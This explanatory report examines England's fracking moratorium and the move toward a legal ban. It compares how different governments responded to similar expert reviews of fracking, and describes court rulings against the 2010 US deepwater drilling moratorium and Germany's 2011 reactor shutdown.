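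This sequence weakened both sides' arguments about the limit. The strict rule had not prevented the tremor, so keeping it would not have reassured residents much. Relaxing it would not obviously have helped either, since the tremor of 1.6 would have breached a limit of 1.5 as well as the existing limit of 0.5. Cuadrilla's survey of the site had not detected the fault that slipped.

The Oil and Gas Authority, which regulated the industry, halted the work. It had already commissioned studies of the 2018 operations, and it concluded from them that nobody could yet accurately predict whether fracking would cause tremors or how large they would be. On 2 November 2019 the government announced a moratorium in England. Its formal statement two days later set out a presumption against issuing any more of the consents that operators need before fracking, until "compelling new evidence" addressed the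 concerns about predicting and managing tremors.

The timing of the announcement raises suspicion of an electoral motive. Members of Parliament had voted for an early general election four days earlier, and opponents of fracking far outnumbered supporters in the government's own surveys. Still, the regulator's finding was reasonable, and a tremor of magnitude 2.9 would have put any government under pressure. Both the evidence and the election gave the government reason to halt fracking, so it is hard to say how much each influenced the decision.

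The exit condition was better than none, because it identified the subject on which evidence was needed and a company could in principle try to meet it. But it did not specify how accurate a forecast would have to be, what size of tremor would be tolerable or who would judge the evidence. It therefore only half met Kaan and colleagues' requirement that the sponsors of a moratorium justify the event that ends it. New evidence would also be hard to gather, because companies had fracked only three shale wells in the country and the moratorium prevented a fourth. It could come only from further study of the existing records, from geothermal projects or from abroad, where the rocks are different.

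### Lifted and reimposed in five weeks

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 drove up gas prices and revived interest in shale. In April the business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, asked the British Geological Survey whether the science had changed since 2019. The Survey reported that forecasting large tremors remained a scientific challenge and that significant gaps in knowledge remained. Britain had so few wells that there was little data for judging the risk elsewhere in the country. Researchers had learned more about what had happened at Preston New Road, but this was not the kind of evidence the exit condition required.

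The government published this review on 22 September 2022 and lifted the moratorium the same day. Jacob Rees-Mogg, who had succeeded Kwarteng under the new prime minister, Liz Truss, argued that more drilling was needed to gather better data and that tolerating more risk and disturbance was in the national interest during an energy crisis. He did not claim that the Survey had found fracking safe.

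The first argument has some merit, because a few closely monitored wells would have produced information that no desk study could. But it did not justify lifting the moratorium for the whole industry, since the government could have allowed research wells as exceptions, with residents' agreement and a published plan for what to measure.

The second argument is a value judgement, which experts could not refute, and Rees-Mogg was unusually open about making it. But whatever the merits of tolerating more risk, his party had promised voters in 2019 that it would not support fracking unless the science showed categorically that it could be done safely.

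Truss resigned on 20 October. Her successor, Rishi Sunak, returned to the manifesto promise, and on 27 October the government restored the moratorium with the same exit condition. The government had changed the policy twice in five weeks based on the same Geological Survey review. No company fracked a shale well between the two changes.

### From moratorium to ban

The UK Labour government elected in 2024 promised to end fracking permanently. In its reply to a petition, *Government revised response* (2026), it argued that ending new onshore licences in England would help to make Britain "a clean energy superpower" and protect future generations.

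By then the dispute was mostly about what counted as fracking. According to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Fracking* (2026), the moratorium covers what ministers call "associated hydraulic fracturing", which the law defines as work that uses more than 1,000 cubic metres of fluid at each stage or more than 10,000 in total. Smaller jobs fall outside it. In a Commons debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025*, an MP complained that Europa could therefore carry out a "proppant squeeze", a smaller operation that also forces sand into cracks in the rock, at Burniston. Egdon Resources had already won permission for one in north Lincolnshire, and Rathlin Energy had applied to do similar work.

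The minister, Michael Shanks, replied that only a "small number" of operations fell outside the moratorium and that he would keep the definition under review, according to Drill or Drop's *Ban on low volume fracking looks unlikely* (2025). A volume threshold has some scientific basis, because larger volumes of fluid create higher pressures. But the academies had identified other influences on the size of a tremor, including how fast the operator pumps, how much fluid it lets back out, and the size of any nearby fault and the stress on it. Cuadrilla reported using about 8,400 cubic metres of water at Preese Hall, so the operation that led to the original halt would have fallen below the 10,000 threshold.

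Campaigners also complained that the moratorium had no basis in legislation. 350.org's petition *Ban fracking* pointed out that any future government could therefore overturn it, as Truss's had done. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws, promised to deliver "the commitment to ban fracking", according to Argus Media's *UK to introduce Energy Independence Bill* (2026).

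The government introduced the Energy Independence Bill on 4 November 2026. The law firm Travers Smith explains in *The Energy Independence Bill* (2026) that the bill removes the regulator's power to grant new petroleum licences, and considers fracking "effectively banned" as a result. *Energy Independence Bill* (2026), by the law firm Bevan Brittan, confirms that the change applies on land as well as at sea. But ending new licences does not in itself cancel existing ones. In June a minister had described the planned measure as covering "new licences that could be used for fracking", which leaves open what would happen under existing licences if a later government began issuing consents again.

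On 2 December, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Energy Secretary to protect Britain from "broken" energy system* (2026) announced that the energy secretary, Miatta Fahnbulleh, was opening the bill's second reading, the first full debate in the Commons. The bill still faced detailed scrutiny there and all its stages in the House of Lords. Northern Ireland's Assembly had just passed its own licensing ban, according to The Journal's *'Important milestone' as Northern Ireland moves closer to fracking ban*. If Parliament passes the bill, reversing the policy will take another act. Felicity Bradstock, in *Britain set to outlaw fracking after decades of debate*, considers this the main advantage of a ban over a moratorium that ministers had lifted and restored at will.

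Nobody has met the 2019 condition for lifting the halt, and the bill makes it largely irrelevant for new projects. Even a perfect method of forecasting tremors would not address the government's case, which rests on climate and energy policy, subjects that the academies' terms of reference had left out.

### Was the 2012 review wrong?

The academies can be defended in part because their conclusion was conditional and Britain never fully met the conditions. In 2012 they asked the government to settle who would pay for monitoring abandoned wells and repairing any damage. In October 2019 the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, reported that arrangements for the costs of closing down wells were still unclear and untested. The industry also never grew beyond exploration, so no one found out whether regulators could cope with it on a national scale.

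The defence is weaker for tremors, the risk that stopped the industry. At Preston New Road, Cuadrilla had surveyed the site, instruments monitored it in real time, and the traffic-light threshold was set far lower than the company's consultants had wanted. Even with these main safeguards in place, the company set off a tremor of magnitude 2.9.

This could be seen as a success. The academies had expected no earthquake above magnitude 3, and none occurred, nor was there any serious damage. On this view, they described the risk correctly and ministers later decided not to accept it, as they were entitled to do.

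That reply is right about the size of the tremors but overstates how accurate the academies' review was otherwise. The academies had expected few people to feel even a magnitude 3 tremor, but a slightly smaller one disturbed people across a good part of Lancashire. Their ceiling has also not held everywhere, since fracking in western Canada caused earthquakes above magnitude 4 within a few years. They were also too confident that operators could control the tremors. The summary of their review stated that traffic light systems would let operators "respond promptly", but a prompt response is of limited use when the largest tremor comes days after pumping has stopped.

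The academies were more cautious in the full text than in the summary. They acknowledged that tremors could follow pumping after a delay, and that there were too few data on faults in the Lancashire shale to tell whether tremors like those at Preese Hall would happen again. They warned that surveys could miss small faults, although they thought such faults less likely to cause tremors that people would feel. A minister who read only the summary would have learned that the risk was manageable, but would have had to read the chapter on tremors to learn that the method of managing it, though promising, was largely untried in British shale.

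Three wells are too few to show whether the academies were right about the other risks. The academies based much of their confidence on Britain's long experience with ordinary oil and gas, including some 200 onshore wells that companies had fracked on a smaller scale. That experience is relevant to leaks and faulty wells, but it does not show how hundreds of shale wells would have performed, and the moratorium prevented anyone from finding out.

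The academies' 2012 finding and the regulator's 2019 finding are compatible. The academies claimed that operators could reduce the risk of tremors, not that anyone could predict them. The regulator found that prediction was still impossible. Between the two findings, ministers had raised the standard from showing that operators could limit tremors to showing that someone could forecast them. The August 2019 tremor was a good reason to ask for more. But if ministers had applied the later standard in December 2012, the academies' review would have given them grounds to keep the halt.

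## Why did similar fracking reviews lead other governments to opposite decisions?

In 2022, English ministers lifted a fracking moratorium and restored it within five weeks, with the same scientific review available for both decisions. Other governments have also drawn opposite conclusions from similar reviews. Australia's Northern Territory lifted a moratorium after experts found that strict regulation could make the risks acceptable, while Maryland banned fracking after receiving much the same finding.

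Governments may have reached opposite decisions because the evidence differed or because the reviewers were answering different questions. The public may have trusted some regulators more than others, or the gas may have been worth more in some places. Politicians may also have decided beforehand and used the reviews to justify their decisions. The cases below strongly suggest that differences in evidence were not the main reason, but they are much less useful for distinguishing economic motives from political ones.

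| Place | Question for the reviewers | Finding | Decision | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Would the state's proposed safeguards protect public health? | Too uncertain to say (December 2014); the state's 2011 draft had proposed permits with safeguards | Prohibition, June 2015 | Made part of state law in 2020 |
| Maryland | Whether and how drilling could avoid unacceptable risks | Risks manageable with best practice and rigorous enforcement (December 2014) | Moratorium, 2015 | Ban, 2017 |
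| Scotland | What does the evidence show? (no recommendations wanted) | Safe extraction possible with robust regulation (July 2014) | Moratorium, January 2015 | Extended indefinitely in 2017; a court found in 2018 that no legal ban existed |
| Nova Scotia | What are the impacts, and what should the province do? | Regulation could address the risks, but fracking should not proceed yet (August 2014) | Prohibition, 2014 | Lifted in 2025 |
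| Northern Territory | Can the risks be made acceptable, how, and are existing rules enough? | Yes, if the government adopts all 135 recommendations (March 2018) | Moratorium of 2016 lifted, April 2018 | Government reported the recommendations fulfilled in 2023 |
| Northern Ireland | What would petroleum extraction do to the economy, environment and society? | Inconsistent with climate obligations | Moratorium on licensing, December 2024 | Assembly passed a repeal bill on 30 November 2026 |

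### Two reviews of the same shale

Parts of New York and Maryland lie over the Marcellus Shale, a gas-bearing formation in the eastern United States. New York announced the result of its health review on 17 December 2014, and Maryland's agencies published their final report two days later. Reviewers in both states could read the same research on places where companies were already drilling.

Maryland's Department of the Environment and Department of Natural Resources (2014) concluded in their *Marcellus Shale Safe Drilling Initiative Study* that the risks of fracking could be "managed to an acceptable level" if operators followed all the recommended practices and the state rigorously enforced them. They admitted that some of these practices were untested. They also lacked good data on the health of people living near wells, did not know where all the old wells were, and were assuming that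 Maryland's shale held only dry gas, which causes less air pollution. The state's seismic network was a single seismometer near Baltimore, far from the shale. To address these gaps, the agencies proposed requiring two years of water monitoring before any drilling, watching the first projects intensively, and adding safeguards if contamination appeared.

New York's acting health commissioner, Howard Zucker, faced similar gaps in the evidence and recommended that fracking not go ahead. According to the New York State Department of Environmental Conservation's *New York State Department of Health Completes Review of High-volume Hydraulic Fracturing* (2014), his department was unsure which health effects fracking might cause, how likely they were and whether safeguards would prevent them. It expected research to take years to settle these questions, and advised against fracking "absent conclusive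 studies that disprove health concerns".

The two states agreed that important data were missing but disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Maryland's agencies were willing to learn from a few closely watched projects. New York's health department placed the burden of proof on those who wanted to drill, and its standard may be impossible to meet, since no set of studies can disprove every concern. Zucker also said that he would not let his own family live in a community with fracking. That reflects his own tolerance for risk, and another doctor with the same data might accept more.

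New York had once been closer to Maryland's position. The state's *2011 Recommendations for Permitting High-Volume Hydraulic Fracturing* would have allowed drilling with safeguards, such as bans on surface drilling within 2,000 feet of public drinking water supplies and within 500 feet of the state's main aquifers. About 85% of the land above the Marcellus would have remained accessible (Oil & Gas Journal, *NY says frac ban would allow wide Marcellus access*, 2011). In February 2012, the health department concluded in an internal analysis that fracking could be done safely under the proposed rules, according to JD Supra. The public learned of the analysis only through a leak.

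New evidence may explain part of New York's change, but a higher standard of proof is the more likely explanation. Maryland's agencies noted that peer-reviewed studies of contamination and health effects had begun to appear only in the previous three or four years, so Zucker had more research to consider than his department had in 2012. But the Maryland agencies had the same studies available and still reached a conclusion close to New York's 2011 draft. New York may have raised its standard partly in response to the new research.

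Lawyers writing in the National Law Review complained that New York had based its ban on "somewhat vague assertions of unquantified public health risk". That description is fair because, in the Red Book's terms, the health department had identified hazards but had not yet characterised the risk. A government may still decide to act at that stage, and New York did not rely on the health review alone. Fazio and Strell (2015), in *Fracking Report Concludes More Health Studies Are Needed*, point out that the health department had no power to regulate or prohibit fracking. The environment department had that power, and in its final statement, quoted by Batikov (2015) in *NY Finalizes Environmental Impact Statement Prohibiting HF*, it cited a balance between environmental protection, public health and economic and social considerations.

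The difference between the two reviews had little effect on the outcome. In 2015, Maryland's legislature passed a moratorium lasting until October 2017, and it banned fracking before the moratorium expired.

### What the reviewers were asked

The Northern Territory's inquiry, chaired by the judge Rachel Pepper, had unusually good terms of reference. Like the British academies, her panel had to determine whether and how operators and regulators could reduce the risks to an acceptable level. It also had to determine whether existing regulation was sufficient and, if not, what had to change and by when. This second question covers whether the necessary safeguards are already in place, which most conditional findings leave open.

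The Scientific Inquiry into Hydraulic Fracturing in the Northern Territory's *Summary of the Final Report* (2018) describes its 135 recommendations as "a complete package", all of which the government had to implement to make the risks acceptable. The inquiry's panel wanted about 30 of them in force before any further exploration, including a ban on drilling within two kilometres of homes and the separation of agencies that promote the industry from those that regulate its environmental effects. Before commercial production, the government had to implement the rest and complete regional studies of water, wildlife and communities, so that people could later tell what the industry had changed.

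Pepper's panel declined to advise on whether to lift the moratorium, calling that decision "inherently political". Scotland's panel was not allowed to make recommendations. According to the Scottish Government's *Expert Scientific Panel on Unconventional Oil and Gas report*, the panel thought that the technology for safe extraction existed, "subject to robust regulation being in place", and that most of the necessary regulation already existed. It was unsure how the industry would affect Scotland's climate targets, and it warned that the most promising areas were densely populated.

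Nova Scotia did ask its panel for recommendations. In *Report of the Nova Scotia Independent Panel on Hydraulic Fracturing*, Atherton, Bradfield and colleagues (2014) judged that none of the possible harms would be catastrophic and that regulation could address the industry's problems. They nevertheless advised that fracking "should not proceed at the present time". They wanted more research first, and a way for communities to give or refuse permission before exploration. The panel insisted that it was not proposing a moratorium, although most people would use that word for a temporary halt with conditions for ending it.

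The panels in Nova Scotia and the Northern Territory thus had similar views about whether regulation could work. The Nova Scotia panel looks less favourable to fracking mainly because it also said what the government should do and took public consent into account. Sorting reviews into "for" and "against" fracking would put the two panels on opposite sides despite how much they agree.

Terms of reference explain the reviews' findings better than they explain the governments' decisions. Scotland, Maryland and the Northern Territory all received fairly favourable conditional findings, but only the Northern Territory went ahead. Governments also write the terms, so a review's question may already reflect what ministers want. Northern Ireland's assessments covered the whole case for petroleum extraction and concluded that it would be inconsistent with the region's duty to cut greenhouse gas emissions,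 according to the Fermanagh Herald. Better-built wells could not remove that objection. The bill that followed removes the economy department's power to license onshore petroleum exploration and production, and will take effect the day after Royal Assent, according to The Journal. It is hard to tell whether the assessments persuaded ministers to end licensing, or whether ministers who already wanted to end it chose an assessment broad enough to support them.

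### Trust in the regulator

Public distrust does not explain why these governments decided differently. The Northern Territory government lifted its moratorium within a month of receiving the report from Pepper's panel, even though the panel reported that, for a significant majority of participants in its inquiry, fracking "is not safe, is not trusted and is not wanted". Nova Scotia's government imposed a prohibition, although independent polling suggested that about 40% of people would support fracking under stringent regulation.

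These figures are not directly comparable, because people who attend hearings tend to feel more strongly than poll respondents. Opposition across the Northern Territory may have been weaker than at the hearings. The government still went ahead, knowing that the people who had taken the most interest did not trust the industry or its regulators.

Their distrust had some basis. Pepper's panel assessed the risks on the assumption that the government would implement its reforms in full, although many people had warned that it might not. The government accepted all 135 recommendations (Northern Territory Government, *Government accepts all recommendations of the inquiry*) and repeatedly said it would finish implementing them by the end of 2022. The Environmental Defenders Office (2023), a group of environmental lawyers who dispute the government's record on the recommendations, pointed out that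 the government had missed that deadline.

Missing a deadline was less serious here because the panel had tied most of the reforms to production approvals, so delay did no harm as long as production waited. In 2023 the government announced in *Scientific Inquiry into Hydraulic Fracturing Final Implementation Report released* that the work was complete, but it was judging its own performance. The arrangement would have been more convincing if someone independent had to certify that each safeguard was working before production could begin.

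Trust may have mattered more in Maryland. The agencies' finding depended on rigorous enforcement, and Governor Martin O'Malley, who had commissioned the study, was about to leave office. He had proposed some of the strictest rules in the country, but their future under his successor was uncertain, as WITF reported in *Maryland Governor Proposes Stringent Fracking Regulations* (2014). A legislator could have accepted all of the agencies' report and still voted for a moratorium because the next governor might not enforce the rules. We cannot tell from the report alone how many legislators reasoned this way.

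### What the gas was worth

Two governments can agree about the risks, trust their regulators equally and still reach opposite decisions if one expects to gain more from the technology. In the earlier worked example, the technology caused a loss of 10 if regulation worked and 400 if it failed, and regulation had an 80% chance of working. The expected loss was therefore 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 400 = 88. A government choosing between going ahead and a ban should go ahead if it expects benefits of 100, and choose the ban if it expects benefits of 50.

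Maryland had relatively little to gain from fracking. Its gas reserves were small compared with those of Pennsylvania and West Virginia, and the agencies expected most of the jobs to last only a few years. Most of the drilling would have taken place in Garrett County, which depended on tourism and on property taxes from the land around Deep Creek Lake, and drilling threatened both.

But drilling could have made a large difference to rural Garrett County, even though it would have made little difference to Maryland as a whole. The agencies estimated that it could bring the county up to 2,425 jobs in the peak year, and that if outsiders filled them all, the county's population of about 30,000 would grow by 8%. The state legislature made the decision, so the small statewide benefit probably counted for more than the large local one.

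New York had more gas at stake, yet its environment commissioner, Joe Martens, concluded that the risks "substantially outweigh any potential economic benefits". He noted that the benefits had shrunk as the state excluded sensitive areas and more towns passed their own bans. As a defence of a statewide ban, this argument is partly circular, because earlier restrictions had reduced the value of allowing drilling elsewhere in the state, but it was still relevant to the decision Martens faced in 2014.

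The Northern Territory fits the economic explanation well. Pepper's panel doubted the petroleum industry's promises about jobs, but its economic modelling indicated that shale gas could bring real benefits, and supporters hoped for badly needed revenue. Northern Ireland also fits, because its economy minister, Caoimhe Archibald, argued that petroleum would bring no meaningful economic benefit.

Nova Scotia is harder to classify because nobody knew how much gas it had. The panel considered four scenarios, from no usable gas to 20,000 wells over 60 years. With 4,000 wells, the province might have earned almost 6 billion Canadian dollars in royalties over that period. Exploration would have narrowed the range of scenarios, but the prohibition stopped companies from using fracking to explore.

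### Were the reviews political cover?

Politicians can use a review as cover only if it supports what they want to do. The reviews in Scotland and Maryland would have given ministers and legislators a respectable reason to allow drilling, so the political cover explanation fits those cases poorly. Party politics does not explain much in Maryland either. O'Malley's successor, Larry Hogan, was a Republican who had campaigned in favour of fracking, but he let the 2015 moratorium become law without his signature and signed the ban in 2017.

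The suspicion is more reasonable in New York. The health department's favourable 2012 analysis stayed confidential. Zucker announced the unfavourable review at a cabinet meeting six weeks after Governor Andrew Cuomo won re-election. Because of the delay, Cuomo did not have to defend a decision during the campaign. That suggests politics influenced the timing, but it does not show that anyone dictated Zucker's conclusion.

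In the Northern Territory, politicians changed course more than the expert advice did. Allan Hawke's inquiry reported in 2014 that a robust regulatory regime could manage the risks and that there was no justification for a moratorium. The Labor Party promised one anyway, won the 2016 election and imposed it. Pepper's inquiry was much broader and consulted far more people, but its central finding was again that good regulation could make the risks acceptable. The government then lifted the moratorium. Ministers may have needed the second inquiry to make a reversal respectable, or its 135 detailed recommendations may have given them safeguards that Hawke's had not, or both.

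Nova Scotia's energy minister, Andrew Younger, cited the panel's work but also named public opposition as one of the main reasons for the prohibition, according to WellWiki's *Nova Scotia Hydraulic Fracturing Ban*. Because he openly acknowledged the influence of public opinion, he was not using the experts as cover.

### The Scottish ban that did not exist

Scottish ministers imposed their moratorium in January 2015, six months after the favourable panel report, to allow time for more research and a public consultation. In October 2017 they extended it indefinitely, and the energy minister, Paul Wheelhouse, promised to use planning laws to "effectively ban" fracking, as Holyrood reports in *Ineos loses fracking court case against Scottish Government*. Pepper's panel accepted this and listed Scotland in its 2018 summary among the countries that had banned fracking.

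The chemicals company Ineos and a smaller firm, Reach Coal Seam Gas, asked Scotland's Court of Session to review what they considered an unlawful ban. The government's lawyers replied that there was no ban. Ministers had been mistaken about the law when they said several times that fracking was effectively banned, according to the passages of the judgment in BBC News' *Judge says fracking not banned in Scotland*.

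On 19 June 2018 the judge, Lord Pentland, agreed with the government. He found only "an emerging and unfinalised planning policy", which gave the court no basis for interfering. He also ruled that the companies' claim for compensation for a breach of their human rights was premature because ministers had not yet made a final decision, as DrillOrDrop (2018) reports. A policy of not supporting fracking would guide planning decisions without determining them, according to LexisNexis' *Court of Session* (2018).

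The Scottish Government won in court by arguing that it had not banned fracking, although its ministers had told the public that it had and had been able to take political credit for it. Its position was legally only a preference, which was harder to challenge in court but also easier for a later government to drop. Ministers finalised the policy of not supporting fracking in October 2019, but the Scottish Parliament had still not passed an act prohibiting it.

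### What the comparison can separate

New York and Maryland provide the cleanest comparison because they reviewed the same technology in the same shale in the same month, so their different findings are hard to attribute to different evidence. Maryland and the Northern Territory both received conditional findings but made opposite decisions, which shows that a conditional finding does not determine the decision. But these two places also differed in how much gas they had, how many people lived near it, who governed them and when they decided, and any of these differences could explain why they decided differently.

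A government that reverses its own decision is a better test, because the geology and the original review stay the same. Nova Scotia reversed its decision in 2025, when Premier Tim Houston's government passed a law lifting the prohibition on fracking. The review panel had set two main conditions, independent research and a test of community permission, and Houston did not wait for either. He argued that the province had to develop its own resources, particularly under the threat of American tariffs. This is good evidence that the 2014 review was not what kept fracking out of Nova Scotia. It does not show how much of the reversal was due to economics and how much to politics, because the tariff threat came within months of an election that had given Houston a large majority.

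## When have courts struck down energy moratoria for want of expert support?

Judges in the United States and Germany have ruled against at least four energy moratoria that governments imposed after 2009. None of the judges held that a moratorium needs the endorsement of experts. They ruled against the moratoria because officials had not connected them to evidence, had skipped a step the law required or had exceeded their powers. Once officials have imposed a moratorium, the companies or regions it harms can ask a court to cancel it. In 2018 a Scottish judge declined to rule against the government's fracking policy because ministers had not finished making it.

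### What a reviewing court asks

A court reviewing a moratorium asks whether officials had the power to impose it, whether they followed the required procedure and gave reasons, and whether the evidence before them supported those reasons. It does not decide whether the technology is safe. Lack of power is the most serious defect, because no amount of evidence can make up for it. Poor reasons are easier to fix, since officials can write a better explanation and impose the moratorium again.

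In the United States, these questions arise mainly under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs federal agencies. A judge may set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. The Supreme Court explained this test in 1983 in State Farm, a case about car safety. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* (2010), applied that explanation to a moratorium on offshore drilling. A decision normally fails the test if the agency:

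- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
- ignored an important aspect of the problem
- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence it had
- reached a conclusion too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

The test is fairly lenient, because judges may not substitute their own judgement for the agency's. Suppose an agency has ten studies of a drilling method and only one finds serious danger. The agency may still order a halt if it explains why that study deserves more weight, perhaps because it was the only one to cover deep water. It will probably lose in court if it never mentions the other nine. Judges also look only at the material the agency had when it decided, so the agency cannot defend its decision with a persuasive study that arrived a month later.

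Companies that can't wait for a full trial may ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends the moratorium in the meantime. They must show that they will probably win, that they would otherwise suffer harm that money can't easily repair, that this harm outweighs any harm an injunction would cause the other side, and that an injunction would not damage the public interest. In ruling on the request, the judge predicts how the case will end.

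### The engineers and the drilling halt

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded. Eleven crew members died, and oil poured from the broken well for months. President Obama gave Interior Secretary Ken Salazar 30 days to report on what further precautions offshore drilling required.

Salazar's counsellor, Steve Black, led the work. He recruited seven experts whom a member of the National Academy of Engineering had suggested, along with others from industry and universities. They reviewed 22 safety recommendations, including one for new equipment on blowout preventers, the stacks of valves and blades meant to seal a well in an emergency.

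The department published its report on 27 May. In the summary, Salazar also recommended a six-month moratorium on new wells drilled from floating rigs and an immediate halt to work on 33 wells already in progress. According to the next paragraph, the seven experts had peer-reviewed "the recommendations contained in this report". An ordinary reader would have assumed this included the moratorium.

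Several of the reviewers wrote to Louisiana's governor and two senators to object to the use of their names. Five of the seven National Academy experts and three of the other reviewers said publicly that they did not agree with the "blanket moratorium". On 3 June the department apologised to the reviewers and acknowledged that it had not asked them to comment on the moratorium.

The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Federal Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling* (2010) traces the error through the drafts. Black emailed the White House a draft at 11:38 p.m. on 26 May, with the moratorium on the first page and the sentence about peer review on the second, directly after the list of safety recommendations. At 2:13 a.m. a White House aide sent back a rearranged text in which the peer review sentence followed the moratorium.

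Everyone the investigators interviewed at the department attributed this to rushed editing. Two of the reviewers accepted that explanation, and a third was willing to assume it was a mistake but said he did not know. Occupational Health & Safety's *New Debate Over Administration's Gulf Drilling Ban* (2010) reports that the acting inspector general, Mary Kendall, concluded that the department had "not definitively violated" the law on the quality of official information. The House Committee on Natural Resources later questioned her independence, partly because she wanted the permanent post. That criticism affects her legal conclusion more than her account of the edits, which relies on time-stamped emails.

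Two of the reviewers told the investigators that they wanted a moratorium based on sound science and engineering. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, the draft the reviewers saw had proposed a six-month halt for exploratory wells more than 1,000 feet deep. One of Black's staff recalled no discussion of a six-month moratorium with the reviewers, so it is unclear how closely they considered this proposal. The experts therefore disagreed with the government mainly about how many wells to stop.

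### Why the judge suspended it

Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply vessels for deepwater drilling, sued on 7 June. Other vessel and shipyard companies joined the suit, and the plaintiffs together employed more than 11,875 people. The government replied in its brief opposing the injunction, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al*, that the moratorium stopped 33 rigs and did not affect the Gulf's existing production. Judge Martin Feldman suspended the moratorium on 22 June.

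Feldman called the statement about peer review misleading, but his main objection was that he could find no link between the report's findings and the "immense scope" of the halt. The report treated wells deeper than 1,000 feet as deepwater wells. Three days after publishing it, the department told operators that the moratorium covered anything deeper than 500 feet, a figure not found in the report. The government's best explanation was that drilling beyond 500 feet requires a floating rig, which might account for the number but doesn't show why a well at 600 feet was too dangerous to continue.

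He also found no analysis of the danger from the 33 rigs, most of which had passed an inspection since the explosion. The report did not explain how long the new safety measures would take to introduce, so it gave no basis for choosing six months. Nothing indicated that Salazar had considered alternatives, such as suspending each rig until it met the new rules.

Feldman was less convincing about what one accident can reveal. The government had cited tests of shear rams, the blades in a blowout preventer that cut the drill pipe and close the well. The blades on three of six tested rigs failed to cut their samples at a given pressure, and in a later study 7.5% of 214 attempts failed. Feldman asked whether it was rational to infer from some faulty parts that all were faulty, and whether all aeroplanes are dangerous because one was. In Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More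 Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, David Guest, a lawyer for the environmental group, also used the aircraft comparison, but argued that a government could reasonably ground a fleet of jets after a crash until it knew the cause.

Guest has the better argument when nobody knows why an aircraft failed and the other aircraft share the suspect part. Feldman noted that no one yet fully knew why the Deepwater Horizon had failed. But the Interior Department had to make this argument itself when it imposed the halt, with evidence that the other rigs relied on similar equipment, and it did not. Feldman accepted that a suspension based on a rational reading of the evidence could be justified despite the economic damage.

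Even if all the reviewers had endorsed the moratorium, the department would still have needed to justify the 500-foot threshold and the six-month length. Their endorsement would have helped only if they had also given reasons for those choices.

### The second drilling moratorium

The federal appeals court refused to reinstate the moratorium while the government appealed. On 12 July, 20 days after Feldman's ruling, Salazar replaced it with a new one that covered largely the same rigs but identified them by their equipment instead of by water depth. He also gave fuller reasons, including that the industry had little capacity to contain a second blowout while it was still dealing with BP's.

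Salazar lifted the new moratorium in October, before it was due to expire and apparently before any court had ruled on whether the new reasons were good enough. In February 2011 Feldman held the department in contempt for imposing it, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar* (2011). The appeals court later reversed that finding because Feldman's injunction had not forbidden the department to issue a new order. Hornbeck had won its case, but the rigs stayed idle for most of the period the first moratorium would have covered.

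### Germany halts its oldest reactors

In late 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's nuclear power stations. The Fukushima accident began on 11 March 2011, and within days Merkel announced a three-month moratorium. It required all reactors that had started up in or before 1980 to close while specialists reviewed their safety. Because the states supervise reactors in Germany, the environment ministry of Hesse issued the orders for RWE's Biblis A and B reactors on 18 March.

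Two expert bodies then advised the federal government. The Reactor Safety Commission, a standing committee of scientists and engineers, examined how well all 17 German reactors would withstand extreme events. It reported in May that they were better protected against floods and power cuts than Fukushima had been. It found no simple division between safe new reactors and unsafe old ones, although some of the older ones were poorly protected against aircraft crashes.

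The Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply included clergy, social scientists, politicians and business leaders. Its members argued that probability estimates could not settle whether society should accept the possibility of a nuclear disaster, and that Germany had less dangerous ways to generate electricity. At the end of May they recommended giving up nuclear power within about ten years. The two commissions roughly followed the Red Book's division between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it. Parliament acted on the Ethics Commission's advice in the summer of 2011, closing eight reactors permanently and setting closing dates for the other nine.

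Hesse had issued its orders about two months before either commission reported. On 27 February 2013 the state's higher administrative court ruled that both orders were unlawful, partly because the ministry had not given RWE a proper hearing. Wieland (2014) recounts that the ministry had argued that RWE already knew the essential points and had commented on them in the media. But commenting in the media did not give RWE the chance to answer the ministry's case for the shutdown.

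The court also found that the ministry had no legal grounds for the shutdown, according to Power Magazine's *Forced Closure of Nuclear Plant Is Unlawful, German Supreme Court Rules*. German law allowed the supervisory authority to stop a reactor temporarily if it broke the terms of its licence or could endanger people or property. The accident in Japan had changed politicians' view of nuclear risk in general, but the ministry had not identified a particular danger at Biblis. World Nuclear News, the industry's own news service, complains in *German nuclear shutdown unlawful* that ministers acted without any independent advice on the plants' safety.

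The ministry may have had better evidence than it used. A German energy-law journal's *Editorial* (2013) pointed out that the orders left out existing studies of what an aircraft crash would do to the reactors. The studies concerned a specific weakness, as the law required. If Hesse had cited them and held a short hearing, its order might have survived in court.

The Federal Administrative Court rejected Hesse's appeals in December 2013, but by then the ruling could not bring either Biblis reactor back into operation. Biblis B was already offline for maintenance in March 2011, RWE did not restart Biblis A when the three months ended, and the new law later cancelled the right to run either reactor.

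### Who paid for the German halt?

A company that proves a halt was unlawful does not necessarily recover its losses. The utility EnBW closed two reactors under the same moratorium and later sued for damages. DW's *EnBW loses damages case over nuclear moratorium* (2016) reports that a court in Bonn rejected the claim in April 2016 because EnBW had not immediately sought an injunction. Wieland notes that RWE had also obeyed at once, even though Hesse had not declared its order immediately enforceable. Under German procedure, a lawsuit would normally have suspended such an order. But a week after Fukushima, few companies would have wanted to be seen fighting to keep an old reactor running.

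The compensation Germany eventually paid was for the permanent phase-out. The Bundestag's *Gerichtsverfahren im Atomkraftbereich* lists, alongside the Biblis case, separate constitutional complaints that RWE, E.ON and Vattenfall brought against the 2011 law. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the law but found that the companies deserved compensation for some wasted investments and unused rights to generate electricity. After a further ruling in 2020, the government agreed in 2021 to pay four companies about €2.4 billion.

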